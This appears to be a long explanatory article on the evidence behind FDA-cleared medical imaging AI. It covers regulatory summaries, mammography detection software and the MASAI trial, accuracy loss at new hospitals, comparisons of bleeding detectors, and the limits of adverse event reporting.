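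The files gave separate information by sex for 145 of the 505 devices and by age group for 117. An overall figure can hide poor performance in some patients. For example, a program with 95 percent sensitivity in four-fifths of patients and 70 percent in the rest has an overall sensitivity of 90 percent.

Lin and colleagues examined the FDA's decision summaries for 691 devices authorized by July 2023. The summaries omitted the number of test sites for 564 devices and the number of patients or cases for 368. Where summaries gave a sample size, the median was 300. Suppose 100 of those 300 cases have the disease and the software finds 90. The true sensitivity could plausibly be between about 82 and 95 percent, and an estimate for a subgroup such as patients over 80 would be very imprecise.

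Only 31 summaries gave the demographics of the people studied, and 60 reported checking whether performance differed between groups of patients. Lin and colleagues found such checks reported for 19 percent of devices cleared from 2021 onward, up from 2.5 percent of earlier ones. But the share with published safety assessment results fell from 37 to 13 percent. Newer devices were also less likely to have a peer-reviewed paper, perhaps partly because researchers had had less time to write one.

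### Not done, not published and not found

People who cite these counts often confuse tests that were never done with tests that were never published. In the data from Windecker and colleagues, only 218 devices have an explicit statement that no clinical study was done. Another 180 have no information either way, and some of those companies may have done a study, so the combined figure of 44 percent "without a study" may be too high. A missing study is also not always a fault. Windecker and colleagues mention software that builds worklists and links scans, which may not need a clinical study to show that it is equivalent to its predicate.

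Products closer to patient care can also reach the market without clinical testing. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 22.8 percent of devices had no reported clinical testing and relied on technical or clinical similarity to a predicate device. Another 68.6 percent had a retrospective analysis, and 8.6 percent had a formal clinical trial.

Defenders of the present system reply, surely correctly, that the FDA sees data the public does not. Companies submit far more than a summary can hold, and the FDA says it put one group of applications on hold over performance testing, which suggests that its reviewers ask for more. Windecker and colleagues accept that the agency may hold unpublished evidence. Lin and colleagues concede that summaries may be incomplete, but say they should contain most data on safety and efficacy.

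The thin public record leaves hospitals unable to compare products, though it does not prove that the FDA is careless. It also limits what anyone can claim for imaging AI as a precedent, because someone who argues from the record that these products are reliable cannot rely on test results that only the companies and the FDA have seen.

The same caution applies to the finding that companies or researchers had tested only 3 of 1,357 devices on patient outcomes. Lunde and colleagues searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, for outcome studies of each device and collected links to registered trials from the FDA's summary pages. They found trials of 34 devices. The main endpoint was accuracy or another indirect measure for 28 devices, a measure of process such as workflow efficiency for 3, and a patient outcome for 3. Twelve of the 34 had posted results. Only 3 of the 1,059 radiology devices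 had trials, so percentages about radiology trials mean little. For example, a co-author's statement in AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes* that a third of them excluded pregnant women refers to one trial.

This method probably misses some trials. The FDA writes a device's page at clearance, so the page will not normally link to a trial that a hospital started later, and Lunde and colleagues acknowledge that companies may have unpublished studies. It is therefore safer to say that the search found three tested devices than that only three have been tested. But even if the search missed nine out of ten outcome studies, about 98 percent of the devices would still have none. Lunde and colleagues also had no comparison group of devices without AI, so the shortage of outcome studies may be a feature of medical devices in general.

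The researchers told AuntMinnie that the lack of public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep", and cited manufacturers' reports and MAUDE, the agency's adverse event database, as sources that clinicians cannot read. MAUDE is a poor example because anyone can search it. More usefully, they suggest that buyers ask a vendor for the trial's registration number and main endpoint, and ask whether the patients tested resemble the hospital's own and whom the trial excluded.

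### Mammography software from 1998

Mammography shows what can happen when software spreads based on early tests. R2 Technology's ImageChecker marked suspicious areas on a mammogram after the radiologist's first reading, so that the radiologist could look again. The FDA approved it on June 26, 1998, according to the agency's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* record.

*Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography* (Hardin, 1999) describes how R2's system scanned X-ray film and marked clusters of tiny bright spots with a triangle and larger masses with an asterisk. Its neural network had learned from hundreds of mammograms, including known cancer cases. R2's chairman told Hardin that radiologists missed about 20 percent of detectable cancers and that the system could recover about 80 percent of those. His 80 percent claim was about what the software could mark, but for a woman to benefit,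 the radiologist also had to pick out the correct mark from the false ones and act on it.

Few clinics used computer-aided detection software for mammography until Medicare began paying more for it in 2002. *Diagnostic Accuracy of Digital Screening Mammography With and Without Computer-Aided Detection* (Lehman, Wellman and colleagues, 2015) reports that radiologists used it for less than 5 percent of American screening mammograms in 2001 and for 74 percent of those in the Medicare population by 2008.

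In 2007, Joshua Fenton and colleagues published the first large study of ordinary practice, which linked 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities to records of later cancer diagnoses. The National Institutes of Health press release *Computer-Aided Detection Reduces the Accuracy of Mammograms* (2007) reports that facilities using the software recalled 32 percent more women and biopsied 20 percent more, with no clear effect on early detection. For every real cancer the software marked, a radiologist had to consider about 2,000 false marks. The researchers estimated 156 false recalls for each additional cancer diagnosed, which is close to the result of the crude calculation from the reader study.

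Only seven of the facilities in Fenton's study had adopted the software, and their radiologists were still learning to use it. Lehman and colleagues therefore examined a later and larger set of 625,625 digital mammograms, taken between 2003 and 2009 and read by 271 radiologists. Sensitivity was 85.3 percent with the software and 87.3 percent without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Specificity was 91.6 percent with the software and 91.4 percent without it, and radiologists found 4.1 cancers per 1,000 mammograms either way. Leaving out each radiologist's first year with the software did not change the results.

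Among the 107 radiologists who read mammograms both with and without the software, sensitivity was 83.3 percent with it and 89.6 percent without it. Radiologists may have paid less attention to areas the software left unmarked, as an earlier reader study had also suggested. Lehman and colleagues advise caution about this subgroup result. Their study was observational, and clinics may have used the software more often on difficult mammograms. Even so, both studies are unlikely to have missed a substantial benefit. Lehman and colleagues estimate that the software costs more than $400 million a year.

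The older software did have a randomized trial. In *Single reading with computer-aided detection for screening mammography* (2008), Gilbert, Astley and colleagues assigned 31,057 women in England to have their mammograms read by two radiologists, by one radiologist with the software, or both ways. The two methods found cancer at nearly the same rate. Since two readers tend to find more small cancers than one, this suggests that the software helped. But no group had a single radiologist without the software, so the trial could not measure how much it helped. That missing comparison was the relevant one for the United States, where one radiologist usually reads each mammogram.

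In January 2020, the FDA's *Radiology Devices; Reclassification of Medical Image Analyzers* moved this kind of software from class III to class II, making it eligible for 510(k) clearance. The FDA recorded a commenter's request to also require data from clinical use where necessary, for comparison with the results from before sale. Fenton, Lehman and their colleagues had made much the same comparison using cancer registries, years after the software went on sale.

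### The MASAI trial

Swedish researchers tested a newer program, Transpara, much more thoroughly in the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, they randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. In the AI group, Transpara gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10, with the program's marks to help them. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that AI-supported screening reduced the reading workload by 44 percent.

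The researchers planned three analyses in advance. The first, a safety check, covered 80,033 women. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, with AI, radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports rates of 6.4 and 5.0 once all the women were included.

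The final analysis dealt with the trial's main outcome, interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a negative screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They tend to be aggressive, and a screening program exists partly to prevent them. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double*, published these results:

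| | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial was designed to show non-inferiority, here meaning that AI-supported reading did not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20 percent. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18). The trial showed non-inferiority because the upper limit is below 1.20, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers, because the interval includes 1. Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, who had 82 interval cancers with AI and 93 without, but a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

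The gain in sensitivity is statistically firmer, but it needs interpretation. Sensitivity here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women at screening, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Without AI, most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found within about two years. Some would probably have been found at the next screening, in which case AI led to an earlier diagnosis. Others might never have caused harm, in which case the women were treated unnecessarily. The European panel favors the explanation of earlier diagnosis, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. Longer follow-up could help settle this. MASAI did not test whether screening with AI reduces deaths.

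Even with these limits, MASAI is far stronger evidence than there was for ImageChecker when it spread through American clinics. The trial supports using Transpara as a partial substitute for the second radiologist. An American clinic with one radiologist per mammogram would be using it differently, and might well have a later version than the one tested.

ImageChecker and Transpara are both neural networks that learned from mammograms to tell signs of cancer from healthy tissue, so both count as discriminative. Transpara uses a more modern kind of network and may be more accurate, but the category "discriminative" doesn't capture that difference. The route to market didn't indicate which product was better either. ImageChecker went through premarket approval, the strictest route, and later showed no benefit in the largest study of its kind of software. Transpara needed only clearance, and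 its best evidence came from a Swedish trial funded by cancer charities and public bodies.

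## Generalization: why accuracy changes at a new hospital

The MASAI results for Transpara come from Swedish screening clinics, and a clinic elsewhere needs to know whether the program will do as well on its own patients and machines. Software generalizes if it stays accurate on patients, scanners and hospitals that differ from those used to develop it. Researchers check this by external validation, which *Machine Learning for Radiomics in Oncology* defines as evaluating a model on data from an independent institution or group of patients.

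External tests of a model often produce worse results than the developer's own. People say that such a model "doesn't generalize", a phrase that covers several problems with different remedies and is sometimes applied to a model that is working exactly as it did before.

### What can differ between two hospitals

Under covariate shift, the distribution of scans, *p*(*x*), changes, but the right label *y* for any given scan *x* stays the same. The new hospital may have older patients, another make of scanner, or technicians who save thicker slices. A radiologist still recognizes blood in these images, but the model may label them less accurately if they are unlike any in its training data. Training on more varied scans can help.

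Under concept drift, the link between image and label, *p*(*y*|*x*), changes. Suppose guidelines change so that 7-millimeter lung nodules no longer need a follow-up scan. The images are the same, but a model that learned the old rule now gives wrong answers. Two hospitals that follow different guidelines differ in the same way, even though "drift" suggests a change over time. The model needs new labels, so more varied scans won't help.

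The mix of easy and hard cases also affects measured accuracy, because sensitivity is an average over all the diseased patients in a test. *Systematic review of commercial artificial intelligence tools* (Weissflog, Keller and colleagues, 2025) summarizes a test of Viz.ai's bleeding detector on 4,203 head scans. The program found 98 percent of fresh bleeds within the brain tissue but 69 percent of older ones, which look fainter on CT. Fresh bleeds made up nearly nine-tenths of these cases. At a hospital where half of such bleeds were older, the program would find about 84 percent overall, even though its sensitivity to each kind had not changed.

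Fracture detection shows the same pattern. *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* tested a commercial program on X-rays of the spine. The program detected 63.2 percent of all fractures in the lower back but only 52.5 percent of the mildest grade. A clinic that sees mostly mild fractures should expect a detection rate close to the lower figure.

### Disease frequency

Frequency is the easiest cause to calculate and probably the easiest to mistake for a model failure. The head CT program still has 90 percent sensitivity and specificity at the clinic where only 2 percent of scans show bleeding, but its results there look quite different.

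| Per 1,000 scans | 10 percent bleeding | 2 percent bleeding |
|---|---|---|
| Bleeds flagged | 90 | 18 |
| Bleeds missed | 10 | 2 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Healthy scans without an alert | 810 | 882 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 50% | 15.5% |
| Share of scans without an alert that are healthy | 98.8% | 99.8% |

The share of correct alarms falls from half to about 15 percent with no change in the model. Staff would see more than five false alarms for every real bleed and might reasonably conclude that the program had got worse. Retraining would not solve this. The clinic could raise the threshold and accept more missed bleeds, or decide that the alerts aren't worth the interruptions.

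Differences in how common a condition is can also look like bias. Weissflog and colleagues describe a study of Aidoc's bleeding detector in which a smaller share of alarms was correct for women, Black patients and patients on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes. The model may well perform differently for these groups, but the share of correct alarms would also be lower if bleeding was rarer among them, so anyone investigating bias needs the sensitivity and specificity for each group.

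### Cues that merely accompany disease

A model may also have learned a shortcut, like those in the experiments by Li and colleagues. The classic demonstration in radiology is *Variable Generalization Performance of a Deep Learning Model to Detect Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* (2018), in which John Zech and colleagues trained neural networks to find pneumonia, using about 158,000 chest X-rays from three American institutions. In three of five comparisons, the networks did significantly worse on X-rays from an outside hospital than on new X-rays from the hospitals that supplied their training images.

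The researchers then trained a network to identify which hospital system an X-ray came from, and it was right more than 99.9 percent of the time. One clue was the metal marker that technicians place in the corner of the image to show left and right. The marker's style and position vary between hospitals and have nothing to do with the lungs.

Recognizing the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia because about 34 percent of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed it, compared with about 1 percent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Zech and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on both sources scored 0.931 on new images from those sources and 0.815 on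 images from Indiana University. Ranking X-rays only by hospital, with every Mount Sinai image above every NIH one, would have scored 0.861 on the combined data.

A model that relies on the shortcut will therefore score well on held-out images from the original hospitals, and even a large test of that kind won't reveal the problem. Pooling data from several hospitals doesn't fully solve it either, since in this case the pooling created the shortcut. Developers have to make sure that the hospital doesn't predict the disease, for example by balancing the number of sick and healthy patients from each one.

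### How large the loss usually is

Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for recent studies that tested the same CT or MRI model on both internal and external data. Only six met their criteria. The median loss of AUC on external data was modest, at about 0.03. They also cite an earlier review of 86 deep learning algorithms, of which 81 percent did worse on external data and nearly a quarter lost at least 0.10.

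Two of the six studies show why the cause of a change in accuracy matters. For a model that distinguishes COVID-19 from influenza and healthy lungs, sensitivity fell from 87.9 to 83.4 percent at the outside site, while specificity rose from 87.2 to 91.2 percent and AUC barely changed. This happens when all the scores are slightly lower on new scans. The model still ranks patients about as well as before, so a lower threshold might restore its sensitivity. A research model for neck fractures kept its sensitivity (85 and 86 percent), but its specificity fell from 94 to 70 percent in a small group of older trauma patients. The model was worse at distinguishing fractures from signs of aging in these patients. A new threshold can't fix that, because any gain in specificity would lower sensitivity.

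*Artificial intelligence for fracture detection on computed tomography* (Husarek, Fuchss and colleagues, 2026) pooled results from 44 studies. Sensitivity was 94 percent on internal data and 85 percent on external data, while specificity was nearly the same on both. The nine-point difference is a poor estimate of how much sensitivity one model loses at a new hospital, because the two figures come mostly from different models and different bones.

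Husarek and colleagues' comparison of commercial products with other models has a similar problem. Pooled sensitivity was 77 percent for the commercial products and 88 percent for the other models. But all the commercial products in the comparison detect spine fractures, for which sensitivity was generally lowest. Much of the gap may therefore come from comparing spines with other bones, although Husarek and colleagues interpret it as a gap between research and clinical practice.

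### Bleeding detectors on the same scans

A marketed product may score low in an independent test because its accuracy has fallen since the maker's test, because it was never high, or because the researchers measured something different. Telling which requires the maker's earlier result, obtained in a comparable way. Weissflog and colleagues identified 19 commercial products for bleeding in the head and found published studies of 13. They asked the companies for their internal validation studies, and none disclosed any.

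*Retrospective comparison of three commercial artificial intelligence algorithms* (Järlevi, Lindbom and colleagues, 2026) avoided part of this problem by running three products on the same 3,902 consecutive emergency head scans from a Stockholm hospital. Of these scans, 176 (4.5 percent) showed bleeding. All three products have FDA clearance and the CE mark, which medical devices need for sale in the European Union. Each ran at its maker's default threshold.

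| | Sensitivity | Specificity | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Product A | 61.4% | 97.2% | 50.7% |
| Product B | 63.6% | 97.5% | 54.4% |
| Aidoc | 90.3% | 99.0% | 80.3% |
| First radiologist, usually a trainee | 86.4% | 99.4% | 87.9% |
| Second radiologist | 95.5% | 99.5% | 90.8% |

Product A missed 68 bleeds and Aidoc missed 17. The patients, scanners and reference standard were the same, so harder cases cannot explain the difference. The choice of threshold cannot explain it either, since Product A also raised more false alarms. Of its 110 false marks, 85 fell on normal anatomy, either the membrane between the two halves of the brain or the large veins beside it. Aidoc flagged 17 of the 24 bleeds that the first radiologist overlooked, and the other two products flagged 3 each.

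Järlevi and colleagues did not re-examine the 3,517 scans that both radiologists and all three programs had called negative. Any scan with a bleed that all five missed therefore counts as healthy, which makes the sensitivity of all five look slightly better than it was.

Nobody outside the companies can tell whether Products A and B lost accuracy in Stockholm or were never accurate, because both makers asked for anonymity and readers can't look up earlier results. Either answer counts against the claim that cleared imaging AI has proved reliable. Two cleared products missed more than a third of the bleeds in an ordinary emergency department, and a hospital choosing between the three products could not have learned this from their regulatory status.

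The sensitivity of Aidoc's detector has also varied between hospitals. Among the tests that Weissflog and colleagues collected, one on 2,188 scans measured a sensitivity of 68.2 percent, and another on 3,605 scans measured 92.3 percent. About 10 percent of the scans showed bleeding in both tests, so frequency doesn't explain the difference. A stricter threshold in the first test doesn't explain it either, because that would have raised specificity, which was slightly lower in the first test (96.8 percent, compared with 97.7 percent in the second). The remaining possible explanations are smaller or older bleeds, different software versions, or a different reference standard. In the second test, the reference standard was the attending neuroradiologist's report, so bleeds that the radiologist overlooked did not count against the software.

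### A drop that is mostly arithmetic

CINA, a bleeding detector from the French company Avicenna.AI, is FDA-cleared and CE-marked. According to Weissflog and colleagues, an early test on 302 scans found 93 percent sensitivity and specificity, and 85 percent of the alarms were correct. A later study tested the program on 58,321 scans from a national teleradiology service, whose radiologists read images for distant hospitals. Sensitivity was 75.6 percent, specificity 92.1 percent, and only 21.1 percent of the alarms were correct.

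The share of alarms that were right fell from 85 to 21 percent mostly because bleeding was rarer in the teleradiology scans. Only 2.7 percent of them showed bleeding, a far smaller share than in the early test. At that frequency, about 27 percent of the program's alarms would have been right even if it had kept its original sensitivity and specificity. Reduced accuracy accounts for the remaining six points or so.

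The drop in sensitivity is more worrying, because how common bleeds are doesn't explain it. At 93 percent sensitivity, the program misses 7 bleeds in 100, and at 75.6 percent it misses about 24. The teleradiology study treated the radiologists' reports as correct and may have used a different version of the software, so the two tests are not strictly comparable. Still, this is one of the more likely cases of a real loss of accuracy in a marketed product. The program also failed to process about one scan in twenty, which sensitivity and specificity don't measure.

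### Software that was never specific

*Artificial intelligence–assisted detection of challenging ischemic stroke on diffusion-weighted imaging* (Jeong, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) tested JLK-DWI, a commercial program that marks strokes on a type of MRI scan. Among 3,986 patients at a South Korean hospital, the program had a sensitivity of 96.0 percent and a specificity of 51.8 percent. The paper does not give the program's FDA or CE status, and one author works for the company that makes it.

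The patients came from a stroke registry, and 91 percent of them had had a stroke. The other 363 had had transient ischemic attacks, which cause stroke-like symptoms that pass, and had no visible damage on the scan. The program marked damage in 175 of these 363, but 95.2 percent of all its alarms were still correct because so few patients were stroke-free. If an emergency department used the program on a group in which one in five patients had a stroke, and sensitivity and specificity stayed the same, about a third of its alarms would be correct.

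The low specificity here looks like a design choice. The program reads only one of the two sets of images that radiologists compare to rule out look-alikes, and Jeong and colleagues say this approach favors sensitivity. Patients with transient attacks may also be unusually hard to classify, though radiologists reached 98.6 percent specificity in their original reports on the same patients.

### Neck fractures

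Aidoc's C-Spine, which is FDA-cleared and CE-marked, flags neck fractures on CT. Husarek and colleagues pooled four independent studies of it, in which its sensitivity was 54.9, 71.5, 76.2 and 89.8 percent. Specificity was at least 94 percent in all four.

Differences in the reference standard, the method for deciding which patients had fractures, can hardly explain so wide a range. *Multicenter, Multinational, and Multivendor Validation of an Artificial Intelligence Application* (Sung, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the earlier studies with the lowest and highest sensitivity, 35 points apart, used much the same method. Both compared the software's results with the radiologists' reports and had another radiologist review only the disagreements. This method is weak because nobody rechecks the cases where the software and the report agree, but both studies shared that weakness. The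 patients, the kinds of fracture or the software versions probably differed.

Whatever the cause, no single sensitivity figure describes C-Spine. A hospital would expect the program to miss one fracture in ten if it relied on the study with the highest sensitivity of the four, and nearly one in two if it relied on the study with the lowest.

### When the reference standard changes

Sweden's first lung cancer screening study illustrates how much can depend on the definition of a miss. *The Stockholm Pilot study for Lung cancer Screening (Stockholm PLUS)* (Grundberg, Kalinowska and colleagues, 2026) reports on scans of 990 women with a history of heavy smoking. Two radiologists read each scan, and AI-Rad Companion Chest CT, a Siemens Healthineers program, also analyzed it. The paper doesn't state whether the program has FDA clearance or a CE mark.

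The study's rules required a follow-up scan or further tests for any nodule with a maximum diameter of at least 6 millimeters, whatever its density. Among the 207 women with such nodules, the software missed the nodule in 23 and put it in too low a category in another 6, a false-negative rate of 14 percent.

The program detects only solid nodules and the solid parts of mixed ones, so the study's rules counted it as wrong when it ignored nodules it was not built to find. Grundberg and colleagues then reclassified the 29 cases under 2025 criteria from the European Society of Thoracic Imaging (ESTI), which are based on nodule volume, and all 29 counted as negative. The program missed none of the cancers that doctors treated during the study.

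The true false-negative rate may still be above zero, because Grundberg and colleagues reclassified only the 29 disagreements. Calculating sensitivity under the new criteria would require applying them to every scan, including those classified as negative under the old rules. The follow-up was also short, so some of the 29 nodules could still turn out to matter. But the 14 percent figure is mainly evidence of a mismatch between the software and the study's rules. The program would have the same trouble at a hospital that follows those rules, but might not at one that follows the newer criteria.

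A study from Massachusetts General Hospital needs similar care. *AI in Lung Nodules on Chest CT* (Sodhi-Kalra, Jha and Digumarthy, 2026) compared an FDA-cleared nodule program with radiologists' reports on 650 scans and found "complete discordance" in 52.3 percent. A scan counted as completely discordant if the program made a detection error, put an important nodule in the wrong lobe of the lung, or got its size or density wrong. Detection errors account for 180 of the 340 discordant scans and include false marks as well as misses, so the 52.3 percent is not a miss rate. One published example of a missed important nodule was 2 millimeters across, although the study generally defines important nodules as at least 6 millimeters. The program did disagree with the radiologists often, and an experienced radiologist sided with the original report in all but two of the disputed scans. But the study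 doesn't report the program's sensitivity, so it can't be compared with sensitivity measured elsewhere.

Another mismatch arises when the software and the reference standard use different kinds of image. According to *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging*, doctors use CT to confirm many spinal fractures that are faint or invisible on an X-ray. If researchers score an X-ray program against CT, the program will appear to miss fractures that no one could have seen in the images it received.

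Accuracy can drop even within the same hospital. *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that a Taipei hospital built from its own chest X-rays and does not sell. On a test set made up almost entirely of fractures, the model found 89.5 percent of them. On 23,251 routine emergency X-rays at the same hospital, its sensitivity was 74.5 percent, and only 24.2 percent of its alarms were correct. The share of correct alarms was low largely because only 2.8 percent of the patients had a rib fracture. The drop in sensitivity probably has several causes. Routine cases may include more faint fractures, and the reference standard had changed from an emergency physician's markings to radiologists' written reports. Later CT scans confirmed some fractures that the model had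 flagged and the reports hadn't mentioned.

### Products that held up

Sung and colleagues tested CINA-CSpine, Avicenna.AI's program for detecting neck fractures, on 328 scans from two teleradiology companies and a university hospital. The scans came from 36 scanner models by five manufacturers, and none of the scans were used in training. Sensitivity was 90.3 percent and specificity 91.9 percent, close to the publicly reported 88.4 and 92.7 percent from the company's internal test. The FDA has cleared the program for moving suspicious scans up the worklist, and its CE mark also covers showing where the fracture is.

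Some of the researchers work for Avicenna.AI, and the test was easier than use in an emergency department would be. Nearly half the patients had a fracture, and the researchers excluded thick-slice scans, patients with metal hardware in the neck, and the few cases on which the radiologists could not agree. Excluding patients with hardware matters because *An overview of the performance of AI in fracture detection* found that hardware in the spine lowered the accuracy of the X-ray program it tested. The result is good evidence that the program works with different scanners, but weaker evidence of how it performs on difficult patients.

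In *Evaluating artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of hip fractures*, Christensen, Elsoe and colleagues (2026) tested Milvue SmartUrgences, which was trained on French images, on X-rays of patients aged 60 or over at two Danish emergency departments. The software is CE-marked, and the FDA has cleared a version derived from it. It answers "yes", "no" or "doubt", and among the 487 patients with a definite answer, it had a sensitivity of 97.4 percent and a specificity of 86.5 percent. Earlier studies across many body parts had found sensitivities of 90 to 93 percent.

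Leaving out the 52 "doubt" results makes the program look slightly better. Specificity falls to 73.9 percent if a hospital treats "doubt" as "yes", while sensitivity falls only to 96.4 percent if it treats "doubt" as "no". The program therefore found nearly all the hip fractures either way, and the main uncertainty is how many unnecessary checks it would cause. The reference standard was unusually strong because a panel of five specialists, who did not see the program's answers, used later scans and medical records to decide who had a fracture.

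A narrow task does not explain why both products succeeded, since C-Spine and the two weak bleeding detectors in Stockholm also do one narrow job. Model type does not explain it either, since all of these programs predict labels or mark findings in an image. Järlevi and colleagues recommend that hospitals test a product on their own scans before using it. To estimate a sensitivity of 90 percent to within about six points either way, a hospital needs roughly 100 scans that show bleeds. At the Stockholm frequency of 4.5 percent, that means about 2,200 scans in total, or eight weeks' worth for a department that does 40 a day. Such a test would easily have distinguished Aidoc's detector from the other two, but it could not have detected a difference of two or three points.

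## Adverse event reports and recalls: what they record and what they miss

A hospital can test a product on a few thousand of its own scans, but the result applies only to that hospital. To learn about failures across the country, the FDA relies largely on reports of individual events, which it collects in MAUDE (Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience), its public database for medical devices.

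Babic, Cohen and colleagues (2025) describe the reporting rules in *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices*. A manufacturer normally has 30 days to report a death, a serious injury or a malfunction that would be likely to cause either if it happened again. It has five days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public. Importers must also report, as must hospitals after serious events. Individual doctors and patients may report voluntarily. The rules cover events involving poor labeling or user error as well as defects.

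A single Adverse Event Monitoring System for all the products the FDA regulates is due to replace MAUDE. The FDA launched it in March 2026 and planned to move device reports into it by the end of May. The move may have taken longer, since *Capitol Forum Analysis of July MAUDE Data* (2026), published in August, still uses MAUDE. Companies have the same reporting duties as before, according to *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026), a commentary by the law firm Morgan Lewis. Outsiders should find the reports easier to search, but that won't fill gaps in what companies and hospitals submit.

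### When a wrong answer is a malfunction

Under the rules, a device malfunctions when it fails to perform as intended. This definition is much harder to apply to software that gives probabilities than to a scanner arm that moves by itself.

Suppose a program gives a patient an 80 percent chance of having a disease, and the patient turns out to be healthy. Babic and colleagues point out that no one can tell from this one case whether the program malfunctioned, because one in five patients with that score should be healthy. Now suppose the program gives the same score to 100 patients, and only 30 have the disease. If the score were right, about 80 would have it, and chance would rarely change that number by more than 8. The program is badly miscalibrated, meaning its stated probabilities don't match how often the disease occurs.

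No one can see this from any single one of the 100 cases. The 30 sick patients look like successes, and each of the 70 healthy ones could be the one in five. A doctor who sees a few of these patients has nothing to report, and a company that receives a complaint about one of them can truthfully answer that it never promised certainty.

Programs that only raise alerts have the same problem. The head CT program, with 90 percent sensitivity, should miss 10 of every 100 bleeds. If its sensitivity fell to 75 percent, it would miss 25. A radiologist who found one of those misses could not tell whether it was one of the 10 the maker had declared or one of the 15 extra. To detect the drop, someone would have to count the bleeds the program caught as well as those it missed, and a report about one patient doesn't contain those counts.

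Babic and colleagues describe other faults that can be seen only across groups of patients. A program may make more errors for one age group or race than for others. A skin cancer program that relies on the contrast between a mole and the surrounding skin may wrongly flag harmless moles on pale patients, an error that shows only when someone compares patients who are otherwise alike. Software can also be useless without harming anyone. If doctors in a busy department find a triage program unhelpful, they will probably ignore it, and nobody will file a report. The older mammography software came close to this. It had no measurable benefit, and no report of a single injury could have shown that.

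The reporting rules can be read as either covering or excluding expected errors. *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?*, a commentary from the consultancy Hardian Health, argues that companies should surely have to report a missed cancer, since the patient could die of it. But a company that declared a sensitivity of 90 percent can maintain that a program that misses one cancer in ten is performing as intended. The number of reports therefore depends partly on which reading each company adopts.

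### What the reports contain

Babic and colleagues matched AI devices that the FDA had cleared from 2010 to 2023 with reports in MAUDE. Their dataset has 823 devices and 943 reports, and the reports are spread very unevenly across the devices.

| Type of product | Reports | Share of 943 |
|---|---|---|
| Identification of microbes in laboratory cultures | 319 | 34% |
| Home blood glucose monitoring | 275 | 29% |
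| HeartFlow, which simulates blood flow in the heart's arteries | 101 | 11% |
| Radiotherapy planning | 48 | 5% |
| General processing of radiology images | 11 | 1% |
| Radiology triage | 2 | 0.2% |
| All others | 187 | 20% |

Two products unrelated to medical imaging, bioMérieux's microbe identification system and DarioHealth's glucose monitor, account for 594 reports, or 63 percent. In Babic and colleagues' table, the four product types with the most reports account for 776, or 82 percent. No four devices can account for more than that, so the table contradicts their claim that fewer than five devices account for more than 98 percent of the reports. It also casts doubt on their finding that reports are more concentrated for AI devices than for other devices, where they put the figure at about 85 percent.

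A product can have many reports without being bad. Many of the malfunctions reported for DarioHealth's monitor were mistakes by users, one of whom had loaded an expired cartridge of test strips. Babic and colleagues suggest that the companies with the most reports may be the most conscientious about reporting. A product with few reports can still have a serious fault. A platform for monitoring hospital patients remotely had only two reports, but both described emergency alerts that never reached the intended staff.

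The reports leave out much of what an investigator would need. All 943 lack the location of the event, which is also missing from 90 percent of reports about medical devices in general. The date is missing from 32 percent. Babic and colleagues say that 73 percent do not show whether the person reporting was a health professional, although their counts of blank and "no information" entries add up to 65 percent. Location matters especially for AI because accuracy can vary so much between hospitals. Without the location, nobody can check whether the reports cluster at hospitals with unusual patients or a particular make of scanner.

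The categories can also mislead. Companies or users classified 91 percent of the reports as malfunctions, 9 percent as injuries and two as deaths. Both people who died had used DarioHealth's monitor, but neither report contained any reason to blame it. One family told the company that the death was unrelated to the monitor, and the other said the user had had many health problems.

A more instructive report concerns a patient whose HeartFlow analysis at a hospital in January 2019 came back negative. The patient later developed serious chest pain and had a CT scan, and the earlier result turned out to be a false negative. Doctors urgently referred the patient for cardiac catheterization, a procedure to examine or treat the heart's arteries from inside. The case went into MAUDE as an injury. HeartFlow then investigated and found that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake.

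Babic and colleagues consider "injury" an inaccurate label here because the device was not the cause. That seems too strict, since the rules cover human error, the hospital received a wrong result from the product it was using, and a regulator would want to know that the result depends on an analyst's work. But the case shows how little we can learn about the model from the label. Someone who counted injury reports as AI failures would include this one, and would discover the mistake only by reading the full account.

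An earlier analysis looked at 266 reports from 2015 to 2021 about devices that use machine learning. According to *From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026), 16 percent of the reports described actual harm, 9 percent described consequences for care delivery, and 4 percent described near misses. One model of mammography machine accounted for 184 of the reports, mainly because of mechanical faults such as arms that moved unexpectedly. Only 25 reports were mainly about wrong or inaccurate results from an algorithm, and one report concerned computer-aided detection.

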